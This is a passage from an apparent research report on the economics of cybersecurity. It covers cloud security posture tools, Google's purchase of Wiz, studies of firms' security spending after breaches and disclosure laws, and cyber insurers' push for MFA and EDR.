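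Bank supervisors also avoided naming products. In April 2020 the council of US bank regulators issued a statement on cloud security that described good practice, including attention to configuration. The council said the statement contained no new regulatory expectations. Four months later, Capital One was fined for failing to assess and manage risk. Another bank's compliance department might reasonably have concluded that it needed to be able to show an examiner the state of its cloud settings. A CSPM tool was a convenient way to do so, but there were alternatives, such as Cloud Custodian.

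Audits that customers demanded probably mattered more in everyday sales. A software company that wants large corporate clients usually has to show them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. Health companies in the United States must meet the HIPAA rules on patient data, and shops that take cards must meet PCI DSS. Nguyen listed SOC 2 and HIPAA among the standards a CSPM tool could report on, and Evident.io advertised "painless security auditing". The tools reduced the work of satisfying auditors, who would otherwise have wanted screenshots and spreadsheets.

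These audits are a weaker private mandate than the one for WAFs, because the auditor asks whether the settings are right but leaves the company to decide how to check them. There was also no deadline, so nobody can look for a rise in sales before it and a pause afterwards. The audits help explain why companies were willing to pay, but not why spending took off in 2021, years after the audits began.

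### The providers' own tools

Cloud providers could have made this category of tools unnecessary. They already knew every customer's settings, and could warn customers or change the defaults at little cost. De la Garza argued that start-ups in this field usually sell a feature that a provider lacks, and that the provider adds it once enough customers want it. By 2019, for example, AWS was telling customers which of their storage buckets were public.

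Cable and colleagues provide the best evidence of what such measures achieved. They found 2.1 million buckets by searching records of internet traffic and guessing names with software adapted from password cracking. More than one in ten of the publicly listed buckets appeared to hold sensitive files, including 683,000 database dumps and 14,400 private keys. When the researchers grouped Amazon's buckets by date, they found that the share with dangerous permissions dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time Amazon launched Macie, a service that looks for sensitive data in buckets, and published a series of articles on safe settings. The share was rising again within a year and kept rising in 2020, although Amazon had added more protections in late 2018.

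Recent buckets may seem worse partly because owners of older ones had had more time to notice and correct mistakes before the researchers looked. Cable and colleagues also point out that the cloud was attracting less experienced users. Their experiment is easier to interpret. They set up 35 deliberately unsafe buckets on each of three clouds. Strangers probed them within 24 hours, while Amazon took four months to send a warning and the other two providers sent none.

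Amazon went further in April 2023, when it began blocking public access by default on all new buckets. Customers now have to deliberately change the settings to publish files. The change protects companies that would never have bought a CSPM tool, much as Microsoft's safer software protected people who had never heard of worms. It does not protect buckets created earlier, and customers can still misconfigure many other things.

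De la Garza expected paid tools to survive by covering several clouds. A company that used both AWS and Azure needed one place to see all its settings, and he thought a provider had no incentive to help customers manage a rival's cloud. Microsoft proved him partly wrong in November 2021, when it extended its security product, Defender for Cloud, to AWS accounts. Microsoft offers basic posture checks for free and charges for the rest. Amazon announced its combined security products in December 2022.

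Wiz's revenue more than tripled between mid-2022 and early 2024 while these alternatives were on sale or free, so the providers' tools did not replace the paid ones among large companies. Small firms that use one cloud may well rely on what the provider includes, but they do not appear in any vendor's figures. By September 2025 Wiz had signed contracts with half of the Fortune 500, according to Lev-Ram. If that is right, and rival vendors had even a few of the others, most of the largest American companies were paying for a tool of this kind by then. The contract figures do not show how many of them act on its alerts.

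### Google's purchase

Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, Google bought the market leader, Wiz. It first offered $23 billion in 2024, about twice investors' valuation of Wiz that spring, and the founders turned it down in July. Google (2025) announced an agreed price of $32 billion in cash on 18 March 2025. Based on Wikiwand's figure of $500 million for Wiz's 2024 revenue, the price was 64 times annual sales. In 2018, the three early vendors together had cost about a fiftieth of what Google agreed to pay for Wiz.

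The deal passed the US antitrust review in November 2025, and the European Commission approved it without conditions in February 2026. It closed on 11 March 2026 (SecurityWeek, *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes*, 2026). Quarterly accounts from Alphabet, Google's parent company, list the final price as $29.5 billion, after adjustments and excluding later payments to Wiz's staff (Alphabet, 2026).

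Those accounts also list Wiz's customer relationships at $4.5 billion and its patents and technology at $3.6 billion. Another $22.7 billion is goodwill, the part of the price that does not correspond to specific assets, which Alphabet attributes mainly to expected benefits from combining the businesses. Several rivals had already copied Wiz's scanning technique, but its contracts with half of the country's largest companies were harder to copy. Many of those companies keep their main systems on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud rather than Google's.

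That is also why Google has not bundled Wiz the way Microsoft bundled a virus scanner with MS-DOS. Offering the tool only to Google Cloud customers would remove the reason most of Wiz's customers bought it. Wiz has kept its name and still works with competing clouds. The purchase is expected to lower Google Cloud's profit margin by a low single-digit amount for the rest of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

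Nearly six months after its sale to Alphabet closed, Wiz reported that almost 90 percent of its customers were using its AI-based security features and that it connected to 300 other products, but it did not disclose revenue. Alphabet includes Wiz's results in Google Cloud's, so the last public revenue figures for Wiz, the leading CSPM vendor, date from before the sale. The same is true of Evident.io, RedLock and Dome9.

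## What studies find firms do after a breach or a new rule

### Why the effect of a breach is hard to measure

A vendor's accounts show how much it sold, but not which customers had just suffered a breach or come under a new rule. Researchers have tried to find out by tracking individual firms, but few firms publish anything about their security. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a dataset in which 1,641 firms voluntarily disclosed such information and 19,266 did not. Researchers therefore count job advertisements, installed products or out-of-date software instead of dollars spent, or they ask managers and rely on their answers.

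Breached firms also differ from other firms. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that successful attacks were more common at larger, more visible and more highly valued firms, and at firms whose boards paid less attention to risk. A large firm's security budget may be growing anyway, so a rise after a breach does not prove that the breach caused it.

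The usual remedy is difference-in-differences. A researcher measures how much breached firms changed, then subtracts how much similar unbreached firms changed over the same period. If security hiring rose by 10 percent at breached firms and 6 percent at the others, the estimated effect of a breach is 4 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the breach.

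The subtraction also removes any reaction the two groups share. If a famous breach frightened every company into buying a product, breached and unbreached firms would change by the same amount, and the estimated effect would be zero. The method is therefore a poor test of whether a landmark incident creates a market among firms that were not breached, though it can show how victims react.

### What attacked firms buy

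*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on purchases. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The study paired each of 102 American organizations that disclosed such an attack in 2019 or 2020 with an organization of similar size in the same industry that had disclosed none. It used a commercial database to identify which security products each had installed in 2018 and in 2022.

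The researchers counted how many of the database's 12 product categories each firm covered, and how many of the five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) in a widely used framework from the US standards agency NIST. They also counted how many of four core categories each firm covered: firewalls, tools that control who can log in, software that protects individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security logs.

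| Average number covered | Attacked firms, 2018 to 2022 | Matched firms, 2018 to 2022 | Extra growth at attacked firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories (of 12) | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| NIST functions (of 5) | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |

Attacked firms broadened their protection more than matched firms did, and only attacked firms expanded in the core categories. But across all 12 categories, matched firms grew about two thirds as much as attacked firms, so most of the increase would probably have happened without an attack. Some of the increase may only reflect a change in how the database classified products between the two years. The total number of products also rose more at attacked firms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

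The study has only one measurement from before the attacks, so nobody can check whether the paired firms had been changing at the same pace earlier. Some of the matched firms may have been attacked without disclosing it, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The database shows antivirus software at only 17.6 percent of firms, although Windows has included a scanner for years, so it evidently misses much bundled protection. It is therefore a better measure of the market for separate products than of how well firms are protected.

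Attacked firms also bought more from large vendors. Their average number of products from the five largest vendors in each category rose from 2.29 to 7.57, while the matched firms' average rose from 2.73 to 7.06. Hajizada and colleagues report a similar shift towards vendors that sell in several categories, but the two groups ended almost level, at 7.31 and 7.25 products. Their statistical test adds 0.01 to each count and takes logarithms, so a change from zero products to one counts more than six times as much as a change from five to ten. The shift to large vendors fits Anderson's remark that managers won't be fired for choosing a big supplier, but the evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for broader protection.

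### Whom they hire

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matched about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 with a public list of breaches, and compared 1,435 breached firms with 87,628 firms that never appeared on the list. In the six months after its first breach, a firm was 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in any given month. The increase was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three. It was larger, at 3.6 points, when the breach involved hacking or card fraud, and absent when the firm had lost a laptop or paper files. That pattern makes it more likely that the breaches caused the increase.

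Firms also became 2.1 points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. Bana and colleagues call this hiring symbolic because it deals with the aftermath of a breach without fixing the weakness. The label is a little harsh, since breached firms often have legal duties to their customers. When a breach led to a sharp rise in news coverage and web searches, firms increased their security hiring more than their legal and public relations hiring. Among breaches of up to a million records, the number of records had almost no correlation with the number of news articles, so coverage did not simply reflect the size of the breach.

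Job advertisements show what firms intended to do, and they miss firms that hired outside contractors. The breached firms were much larger, posting about 129 advertisements a month against 11 at the other firms. The researchers compared each firm with its own past, which removes fixed differences in size, but large firms might still have been following a different trend.

Breached firms were 1.6 percent of the sample but placed about 15 percent of its security advertisements. A breach added 0.4 or 1.1 advertisements a month per firm, depending on the statistical model. At those rates, even if all 1,435 breached firms had suffered their breaches at the same time, total security advertising in the sample would have risen by only roughly 2 to 5 percent. If purchases of security products follow the same pattern, victims alone cannot create a market.

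### When a breach changes nothing

Most breaches seem to lead to no extra spending. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used a British government telephone survey from 2018 to 2020, in which 722 firms described their most disruptive breach of the past year. Only 4.2 percent, or about 30 firms, said they had increased security spending in response. The odds of an increase rose by about 27 percent with each step up a 12-step scale of breach cost, which ran from under £100 to over £5 million.

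That estimate depends on answers from about 30 firms. Shaikh and Siponen also report that cost mattered more when an outsider had discovered the breach, but this result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Under an ordinary two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9 percent of the time.

The British result is compatible with the American ones. The typical breach in the survey cost a few thousand pounds at most, and the most common type was phishing, where attackers send deceptive messages. Ransomware made up only 13 percent. A firm that paid for a new tool from its existing budget might also not have reported higher spending.

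Interviews with security chiefs give a much more positive picture. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 security executives and managers in healthcare, finance, retail and government. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), 81 percent said that senior management supported their work and 88 percent that their budgets had grown. Some said management wanted to fund projects faster than they could hire people to run them, according to My TechDecisions. The study included only people willing to discuss their security programmes and had no comparison group, and Moore and colleagues cautioned that the findings do not generalize to the whole profession. The interviews show how budgets get approved, but comparisons of breached and unbreached firms are far better evidence of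 what a breach does.

Surveys of what firms plan to do give higher figures than the British survey. Leyden (2025) reports that in IBM's annual study of breached organizations, 49 percent planned to invest more in security after the breach, down from 63 percent the year before. Some of these plans may not lead to purchases, and the one-year drop may be partly due to a different set of respondents. Some of the specialists Leyden interviewed thought boards had realised that spending in reaction to a breach does little good, while others called the decline foolhardy.

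### How long the reaction lasts

The extra breadth that Hajizada and colleagues measured was still present two to three years after the attacks. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* summarizes work by Jensen and Paine, who found that local governments increased their spending on information technology over the 24 months after a ransomware attack. Yields on the governments' bonds gradually fell, which Jensen and Paine attribute to the lower risk of another attack. Some of the technology spending may have gone to replacing ruined machines. The hiring study covers only the six months after a breach, and the effect was still growing at the end of that period.

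The money for security may come partly from other projects. *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) matched breached firms with similar ones and found that breached firms spent more intensively on information technology but started fewer new projects. Kamiya and colleagues found that firms which lost customers' financial information cut their total investment in the short run, reduced the chief executive's bonus and strengthened risk management. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* (Garg) estimates that an attack also raises a firm's cash from 23 percent of its assets to about 27 percent, and that the increase lasts for years. Cash can cover the cost of the next breach, so holding it is an alternative to buying products meant to prevent one.

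### Whether competitors react

There is much less evidence on whether firms buy protection after another firm's breach, as they would have to for incidents to create markets. Garg found that firms in the same industry and area as a victim also increased their cash holdings, so they evidently noticed the attack, but this doesn't show that they bought protection.

Security specialists interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision* said that directors without technical knowledge often ask "Could that happen to us?" when an attack is in the news. The security chief may respond with a budget request or simply reassure the board. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of Finnish security managers who followed other firms' choices when selecting products. Such imitation could spread a product, good or bad, well beyond the firms that were attacked.

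*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) contains better, though incidental, evidence that firms react to danger elsewhere. It tracked the age of the software that companies used to run their websites. After a security flaw in Apache, the most popular such program, became public in mid-2002, many firms inside and outside California quickly moved to the corrected version. The change was large enough that the paper starts its main analysis after it. These firms had not necessarily suffered a breach, and no rule required them to act. But the new version was free and fixed one specific flaw, so upgrading was a much easier decision than buying a firewall for $15,000 a server.

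### What disclosure laws require

A breach prompted California to pass the first general disclosure law. While the bill was before the legislature, intruders broke into a state data centre that held information about legislators and state employees. The centre's managers waited two months to tell the people affected. The legislature then passed the bill with no votes against. The governor signed it in September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. It required companies to promptly tell Californian customers if an intruder had obtained certain personal data. No other state had such a law in force until 2005, but by 2018 all 50 did.

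Disclosure laws raise the potential loss in the Gordon-Loeb model because a firm can no longer keep a breach secret. Customers may leave and lawyers may sue, so the firm may spend more on prevention.

Customers and investors often punish a breached firm only mildly. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied a large breach at an American retailer and found no loss of revenue after the company disclosed it. This was only one retailer, and customers with more competing shops nearby might behave differently. When criminals take personal data, investors do react. Kamiya and colleagues put the average loss at 1.1 percent of the firm's market value, and their published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), reports that the loss was much larger than the attack's direct costs. A review cited by Bana and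 colleagues gives a smaller average loss of 0.3 percent for breaches in general, apart from a few catastrophic ones.

### Whether disclosure laws changed investment

Murciano-Goroff has the best design for studying how firms responded to the California law. He used the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages to collect the name and version of the software behind the websites of 213,810 companies. Companies that install updates promptly run newer software, which has fewer known flaws. The law required companies to notify Californian customers of a breach wherever the company had its head office. To separate covered from uncovered firms, he therefore used businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocery stores and nursing homes, and dropped the states bordering California.

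After the law, Californian firms using Apache ran software about a third of a month newer than they otherwise would have. The software's average age was 19 months, so this was a 1.7 percent improvement, or up to 2.7 percent under different assumptions about firms that hid their version number. Firms with more than 250 employees improved by 6.6 to 7.9 percent. Firms using Microsoft's web server did not change measurably, but their servers reported only major versions, so smaller updates would not have been visible.

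Only California had the law, so the effects of other events on Californian firms in those years could be mistaken for effects of the law. Installing free updates is also only a small part of security. But the result suggests that a rule that names no product may not lead firms to buy many products. In the same data, companies with older software were more likely to have a publicly reported hack. If the age of the software caused that difference, software 1.7 percent newer would lower the odds of a hack by about 0.3 percent.

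Rules appear to have more effect when they offer a more specific reward. Many state laws excuse a firm from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker, who found that organizations invested more in encryption in states with this exemption. The exemption gave encryption a clear benefit that a manager could explain to a finance department, much as Requirement 6.6 did for WAFs.

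Other researchers studied listed companies' finances. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that firms were more likely to increase security investment after their state passed a law, and that investors then demanded a lower return, which suggests they considered the firms safer. The effect was weaker for firms that had already acted. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that firms also held more cash after the laws passed, which suggests that managers felt more exposed. Both findings could be true, since a manager can invest in security and still hold cash in case it fails.

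### Whether the laws reduced harm

Studies of the laws' results are more divided. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission across states as the laws took effect, and estimated a fall of 6.1 percent. An earlier draft found no statistically significant effect, according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008), so the result depended on the data or the method. At most 35 percent of known identity thefts came from company breaches, so if the laws affected only those thefts, they must have prevented at least 17 percent of them. Some of that reduction could have come from customers who watched their accounts more closely after a warning, with no change in the firm's security.

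Studies that count breaches disagree on whether notification laws reduce them. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared states before and after they adopted laws between 2003 and 2018. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, whatever the type of firm, breach or law. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, also made use of the fact that states adopted the laws at different times, but found a significant reduction in breaches, especially among firms that relied on sensitive customer data. They also found firms under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls.

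Both studies are hard to interpret because the laws required firms to announce breaches, many of which they could previously have kept secret. A law that prevented some breaches and exposed others might leave the public count unchanged, so the finding of no decrease may hide a real improvement. The same bias makes a measured reduction more convincing. But a national company already had to notify its Californian customers, so its home state's later law may have changed little, and a large reduction from that law would be surprising. Breach counts don't settle whether the laws reduced breaches. The age of web server software is a better guide to firms' effort because the version a company runs is visible whether or not it discloses a breach.

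*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft reports had followed the same path beforehand. This avoids another weakness of the simpler comparisons, which can use states that already have a law as the baseline for states that adopt one later. Laws that also required firms to notify a regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10 percent, while some other laws were followed by a rise of about 4 percent, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. A regulator can investigate and penalize a firm, while a customer who receives a letter can do little to it. However, the study measures thefts that consumers report, and a notification letter may prompt people to check their accounts and report a theft they would have missed.

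### Purchases made under pressure

Hospitals are the best place to compare forced and voluntary purchases, because American law requires them to have some security and to disclose breaches, and an industry association surveys which systems they use. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) separated investments made before any failure from those made after one. The sample was 2,386 healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary*. The paper's model estimates how a factor changes an organization's chance of suffering its next failure in a given period.

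Kwon and Johnson found that organizations that invested in security proactively had fewer security failures, and got more for their money, than those that invested reactively. Proactive investment helped less when it was made under outside pressure, and they concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison cannot fully support it, because organizations that buy protection voluntarily are probably better run in other ways. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,083 managers in Europe, Britain and the United States, found that larger and high-tech firms took a more proactive approach, while firms in general complained of limited money and scarce skills. A voluntary buyer may suffer fewer breaches because it has good staff. In that case, the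 same product would do less for a reluctant buyer, whether or not a rule forced the purchase. A forced purchase can still be better than none, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to write a rule.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches overall. The researchers distinguished symbolic adopters, which have a product or policy mainly to appear responsible, from substantive adopters, which change their daily work. Substantive adopters did benefit, though only after some time, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*.

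Angst and colleagues inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size, age and membership of a larger group, without observing staff using the systems. A small, old hospital might get little from a security system because it cannot afford anyone to run it, even if its managers meant to use it. The study is therefore good evidence that the same purchase produces different results in different hospitals, but weaker evidence about motives. Larger hospitals also offer more targets and may notice and report more breaches, which could hide some of the benefit of their extra systems.

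Other work finds that security products do help. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gandal, Moore and others, which found that firms were significantly less likely to suffer a breach if they had adopted security products before an incident. They call that evidence causal, but three of them also worked on the 2023 study. The hospital results do not contradict it if a product's benefit depends on who runs it.

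Rules may help organizations with the worst security the most. Kroll (2014), a security company whose survey data Kwon and Johnson used in another study, reports that compliance with rules such as HIPAA improved protection of patient data among hospitals with the worst security. It also reports that hospitals that regularly updated a security plan got far more from their spending. Kroll sells advice on such plans, so it had a commercial interest in that result.

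## Insurers and large customers as rule-makers, 2018 to 2026

Card networks made security demands binding on shops by changing their contracts, without any new law. Since 2018, insurers have made similar demands of the firms they cover, and large companies have made them of their smaller software and service suppliers.

### The application form as a checklist

Cyber insurance covers some of the costs of an attack, such as system restoration, lost income, legal claims and sometimes a ransom. Before quoting a price, an insurer asks the applicant to fill in a questionnaire about its business and security. Insurers may follow up with interviews, scans or audits, but for small firms they often rely on the questionnaire alone because the premium is too low to cover further checks.

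In *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (2024), Adriko and Nurse collected 68 cyber insurance application forms issued in Britain, the United States and Australia between 2016 and 2023. The forms had 26 security questions on average, but some had fewer than five and one had 168. Typical questions were whether the applicant encrypted sensitive data, backed it up at least weekly, or installed critical updates within 30 days.

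An insurer can use an applicant's answers to set the price, limit the cover or turn the applicant away. If it turns away everyone who answers no to a particular question, whatever that question asks for becomes a private mandate for any firm that needs the insurance. Firms cannot always go without it, because a bank or large customer may insist on it.

### Ransomware losses and the price of cover

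Insurers had little reason to be strict until ransomware became expensive. According to *A Hard Reset 2.0* (2022), a report by the British insurance broker Howden, the average ransom paid by American companies rose by nearly 300 percent in 2020. In 2021 the average American victim suffered 22 days of disruption. Criminals had also begun copying files before locking them, then threatening to publish the copies, so a company with good backups might still pay.

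These losses came as more companies were buying cover. *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the share of one large broker's clients with cyber cover rose from 26 percent in 2016 to 47 percent in 2020. Insurers' payouts rose above 70 percent of premiums, past their break-even point, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Insurance Price Increases Highlight Ransomware Defense*.

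Insurers responded by raising prices. US premiums grew by nearly 61 percent in 2021, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. That growth reflects both higher prices and new customers. Howden's *Ukraine war and cyber resilience combine to temper global ransomware activity* (2022) isolates price better and reports an average increase of 105 percent in April 2022. One speaker in an industry interview published by NetDiligence (2021) had heard of a premium that rose from $20,000 to $200,000.

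Some firms could not get cover at any price. Intelligent Insurer's *‘Exponential’ rise in claims pushes IT security laggards out of cyber market* reports a survey of American brokers for the third quarter of 2021, which found insurers refusing to insure clients with weak security. GAO's *Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability* reports that insurers cut coverage limits or raised premiums for schools, hospitals and public bodies. Neither source counts refusals, so it is unclear how many firms insurers turned away.

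### Why insurers chose these two controls

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on each computer and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program encrypting thousands of files. Security staff can then cut the computer off from the network. EDR may catch an intruder who uses the company's own administrative tools, which a signature-based antivirus scanner would miss.

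MFA and EDR both addressed the way ransomware gangs worked. Howden reports that 40 percent of successful attacks came through remote-access software and 33 percent through phishing, which often captures passwords. MFA makes both routes harder, and EDR gives staff a chance to stop an intruder who gets in anyway.

Both products had been on sale for years. Companies had sold login tokens since the 1980s, and CrowdStrike, one of the best-known EDR sellers, had offered its product since 2013. By June 2022 Howden listed both among the minimum controls that insurers expected, along with tested basics such as backups, encryption and staff training. Marlin (2022) testified to an advisory council of the US Labor Department that clients with strong controls typically faced smaller price increases.

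Insurers sometimes went further than the card networks and steered clients towards particular suppliers. One speaker in the NetDiligence interview said insurers' head offices were requiring endpoint protection from "certain vendors or pre-approved vendors". Such lists help buyers who cannot judge quality, provided the insurer chooses products by their effect on claims. Commercial ties may also influence the choice. Howden's report on the controls insurers wanted included an interview in which CrowdStrike, a Howden partner, recommended EDR.

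### Colonial Pipeline and the orders of 2021

In May 2021, the best-known ransomware attack of the period led Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the American East Coast, to shut down its pipeline for several days. The attack led to brief gasoline shortages, according to GAO. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress that the intruders had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

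President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May, five days after the company discovered the attack. Officials had been preparing it since the SolarWinds intrusion. It gave civilian federal agencies 180 days to adopt MFA and told them to deploy EDR. On 28 May, the Transportation Security Administration, which regulates pipeline security, ordered major pipeline operators to report attacks. In July it ordered them to adopt specific protections against ransomware.

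These public mandates covered federal agencies and pipeline operators, not ordinary companies. New York had generally required the banks and insurers it licenses to use MFA for remote access since March 2018, and a federal rule extended a similar duty to mortgage lenders and other non-bank financial firms in June 2023. In 2021 no such rule covered most manufacturers or law firms, so when they adopted MFA to renew a policy, the pressure came from insurers rather than regulators.

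Insurers had also started to tighten their terms before Colonial was attacked. GAO's report, published that same month, already described higher prices and lower limits. Colonial may have made directors readier to pay for cover, and 93 percent of the brokers surveyed that autumn reported rising demand. But insurers were reacting to many claims, most of which never made the news. They could measure their steady losses from ransomware, whereas a manager at an uninsured firm had to guess how likely an attack was.

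The Colonial Pipeline attack also shows a limit of insurance as a source of rules. Insurers ask for controls that reduce their own payouts, and drivers who could not buy gasoline had no claim on Colonial's policy. GAO found that insurers were excluding losses from cyber warfare and infrastructure outages, which may do the most harm to people outside the insured company.

### What firms adopted

The best figures on use come from Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker. In Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), 82 percent of organizations reported using advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), that share had reached 91 percent by 2025, and MFA use was between 90 and 100 percent.

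Those figures leave out the period before insurers tightened their terms, so they cannot show how much effect the tightening had. They also come from questionnaires that firms filled in about themselves, often to get insurance. In a 2022 survey by Marsh and Microsoft, reported by Insurance Journal (2022), 41 percent of respondents said their insurer had affected their security measures. Insured firms were more likely to adopt controls, but this may be because cautious managers buy both insurance and security.

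CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue grew 75 percent in the year to January 2021, 65 percent the next year and 48 percent the year after, with no sudden jump. The dollar increase was larger each year, at about $450 million, $680 million and $830 million. Demand for EDR was therefore growing fast before insurers insisted on it, and their pressure may have helped to sustain that growth.

The ransomware study by Hajizada and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Its matched firms, which had not disclosed an attack, covered no more of the four core product categories on average in 2022 than in 2018, although those categories include login controls and endpoint protection. If insurers had pushed most American firms into buying new products, that average should have risen. However, the study's database misses much bundled protection. Microsoft, for example, includes basic MFA with its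 business accounts at no extra charge, so a firm could satisfy its insurer by turning on a feature it already had.

### Whether the controls reduced losses

Marsh McLennan compared organizations' questionnaire answers with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the chance of an incident among organizations without the control by the chance among those with it, so a ratio of 2 means that organizations without the control were twice as likely to report an incident.

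| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces safe settings on all systems | 5.58 |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 |
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| MFA for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 |
| All three uses of MFA together | 1.44 |

The two ratios below 1 are for limited uses of MFA. Organizations that required it for administrator accounts, for example, were slightly more likely to report an incident than those that did not. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. Using MFA everywhere helped, though less than endpoint security did. The top figure depends on the few organizations that did not enforce safe settings, since 96 percent did. The analysis also looked at each control separately, although a firm that runs EDR well probably does other things well too.

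Researchers at Microsoft, which sells MFA tools, found a much stronger effect for individual accounts. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated that MFA cut the risk of an account being taken over by about 99 percent. The two findings are compatible because a company may have thousands of accounts, and an intruder needs only one without MFA, as at Colonial.

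*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses insurers' results to argue that their demands on clients did some good. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the gap in the share of premiums paid out in claims between the five best and five worst performers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The paper attributes part of the gap to careful selection of clients, required controls and advice. But selection alone would lower an insurer's losses without making any client safer. With only five insurers in each group, sorted by their results, one or two very large claims could also widen the gap by chance.

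The same paper acknowledges that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers improve security, partly because insured victims can afford to pay ransoms, which encourages more attacks. Adriko and Nurse found that insurers mostly asked whether a control existed, not whether it worked. Of the 68 forms they studied, 96 percent had no questions matching the recovery part of the NIST framework. They conclude that the forms only partly reflect good practice. But 39 of the forms date from before 2020, so the sample may understate what insurers asked as ransomware losses grew, and it leaves out any follow-up checks.

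### Wrong answers

A checklist depends on accurate answers, but *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) warns that applicants may give incomplete or deliberately misleading ones. Some errors come from the questions. Adriko and Nurse give the example of a form that asks whether the applicant updates its antivirus software monthly. A firm that updates it every two weeks might truthfully answer no.

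In July 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers it used it only on its firewall, not on its servers. The company agreed to the cancellation within weeks.

The threat of losing cover gives managers a reason to answer insurers' questions carefully, but the loss itself comes after the attack, when the security control can no longer help. Insurers also do not always win disputes over these answers. The law firm Bird & Bird describes a case in which a court in Tübingen, Germany, ordered an insurer to pay despite its complaint about the customer's answers.

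### Cheaper cover and looser terms

Cyber insurance prices had begun to fall by late 2023. In a report covered by Insurance Journal (2024), Howden credited better security, including MFA, for a drop in claims even as ransomware attacks increased. Howden's 2022 report had attributed an earlier lull in attacks to the war in Ukraine, which it said had distracted ransomware gangs on both sides.

Prices kept falling after claims rose again. Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* reports that American premiums fell 7 percent in 2024, to $9.14 billion, while claims rose almost 40 percent. Incidents reached record levels in 2025, but premiums fell a further 11 percent and insurers broadened their cover, according to the broker Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update*.

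Competition is the most likely reason. *Cygenesis* (2026), by Howden's reinsurance arm, Howden Re, found that insurers had prepared for growth that did not come, leaving more cover for sale than customers wanted. An insurer that insists on an expensive control in such a market may lose the client to a rival. Insurers can also afford to be lenient because payouts remain well below the 70 percent of premiums that prompted the earlier crackdown. American insurers paid out 53 percent in 2025, the first time since the pandemic that the figure had passed 50, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

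Insurers may still have required MFA and EDR even as prices fell and cover broadened. By 2025 most of Marsh's clients had both, so insurers could keep the requirements without losing many customers. Marsh had shifted to advising clients on using them well, for example by installing EDR on every computer and choosing forms of MFA that phishing cannot defeat.

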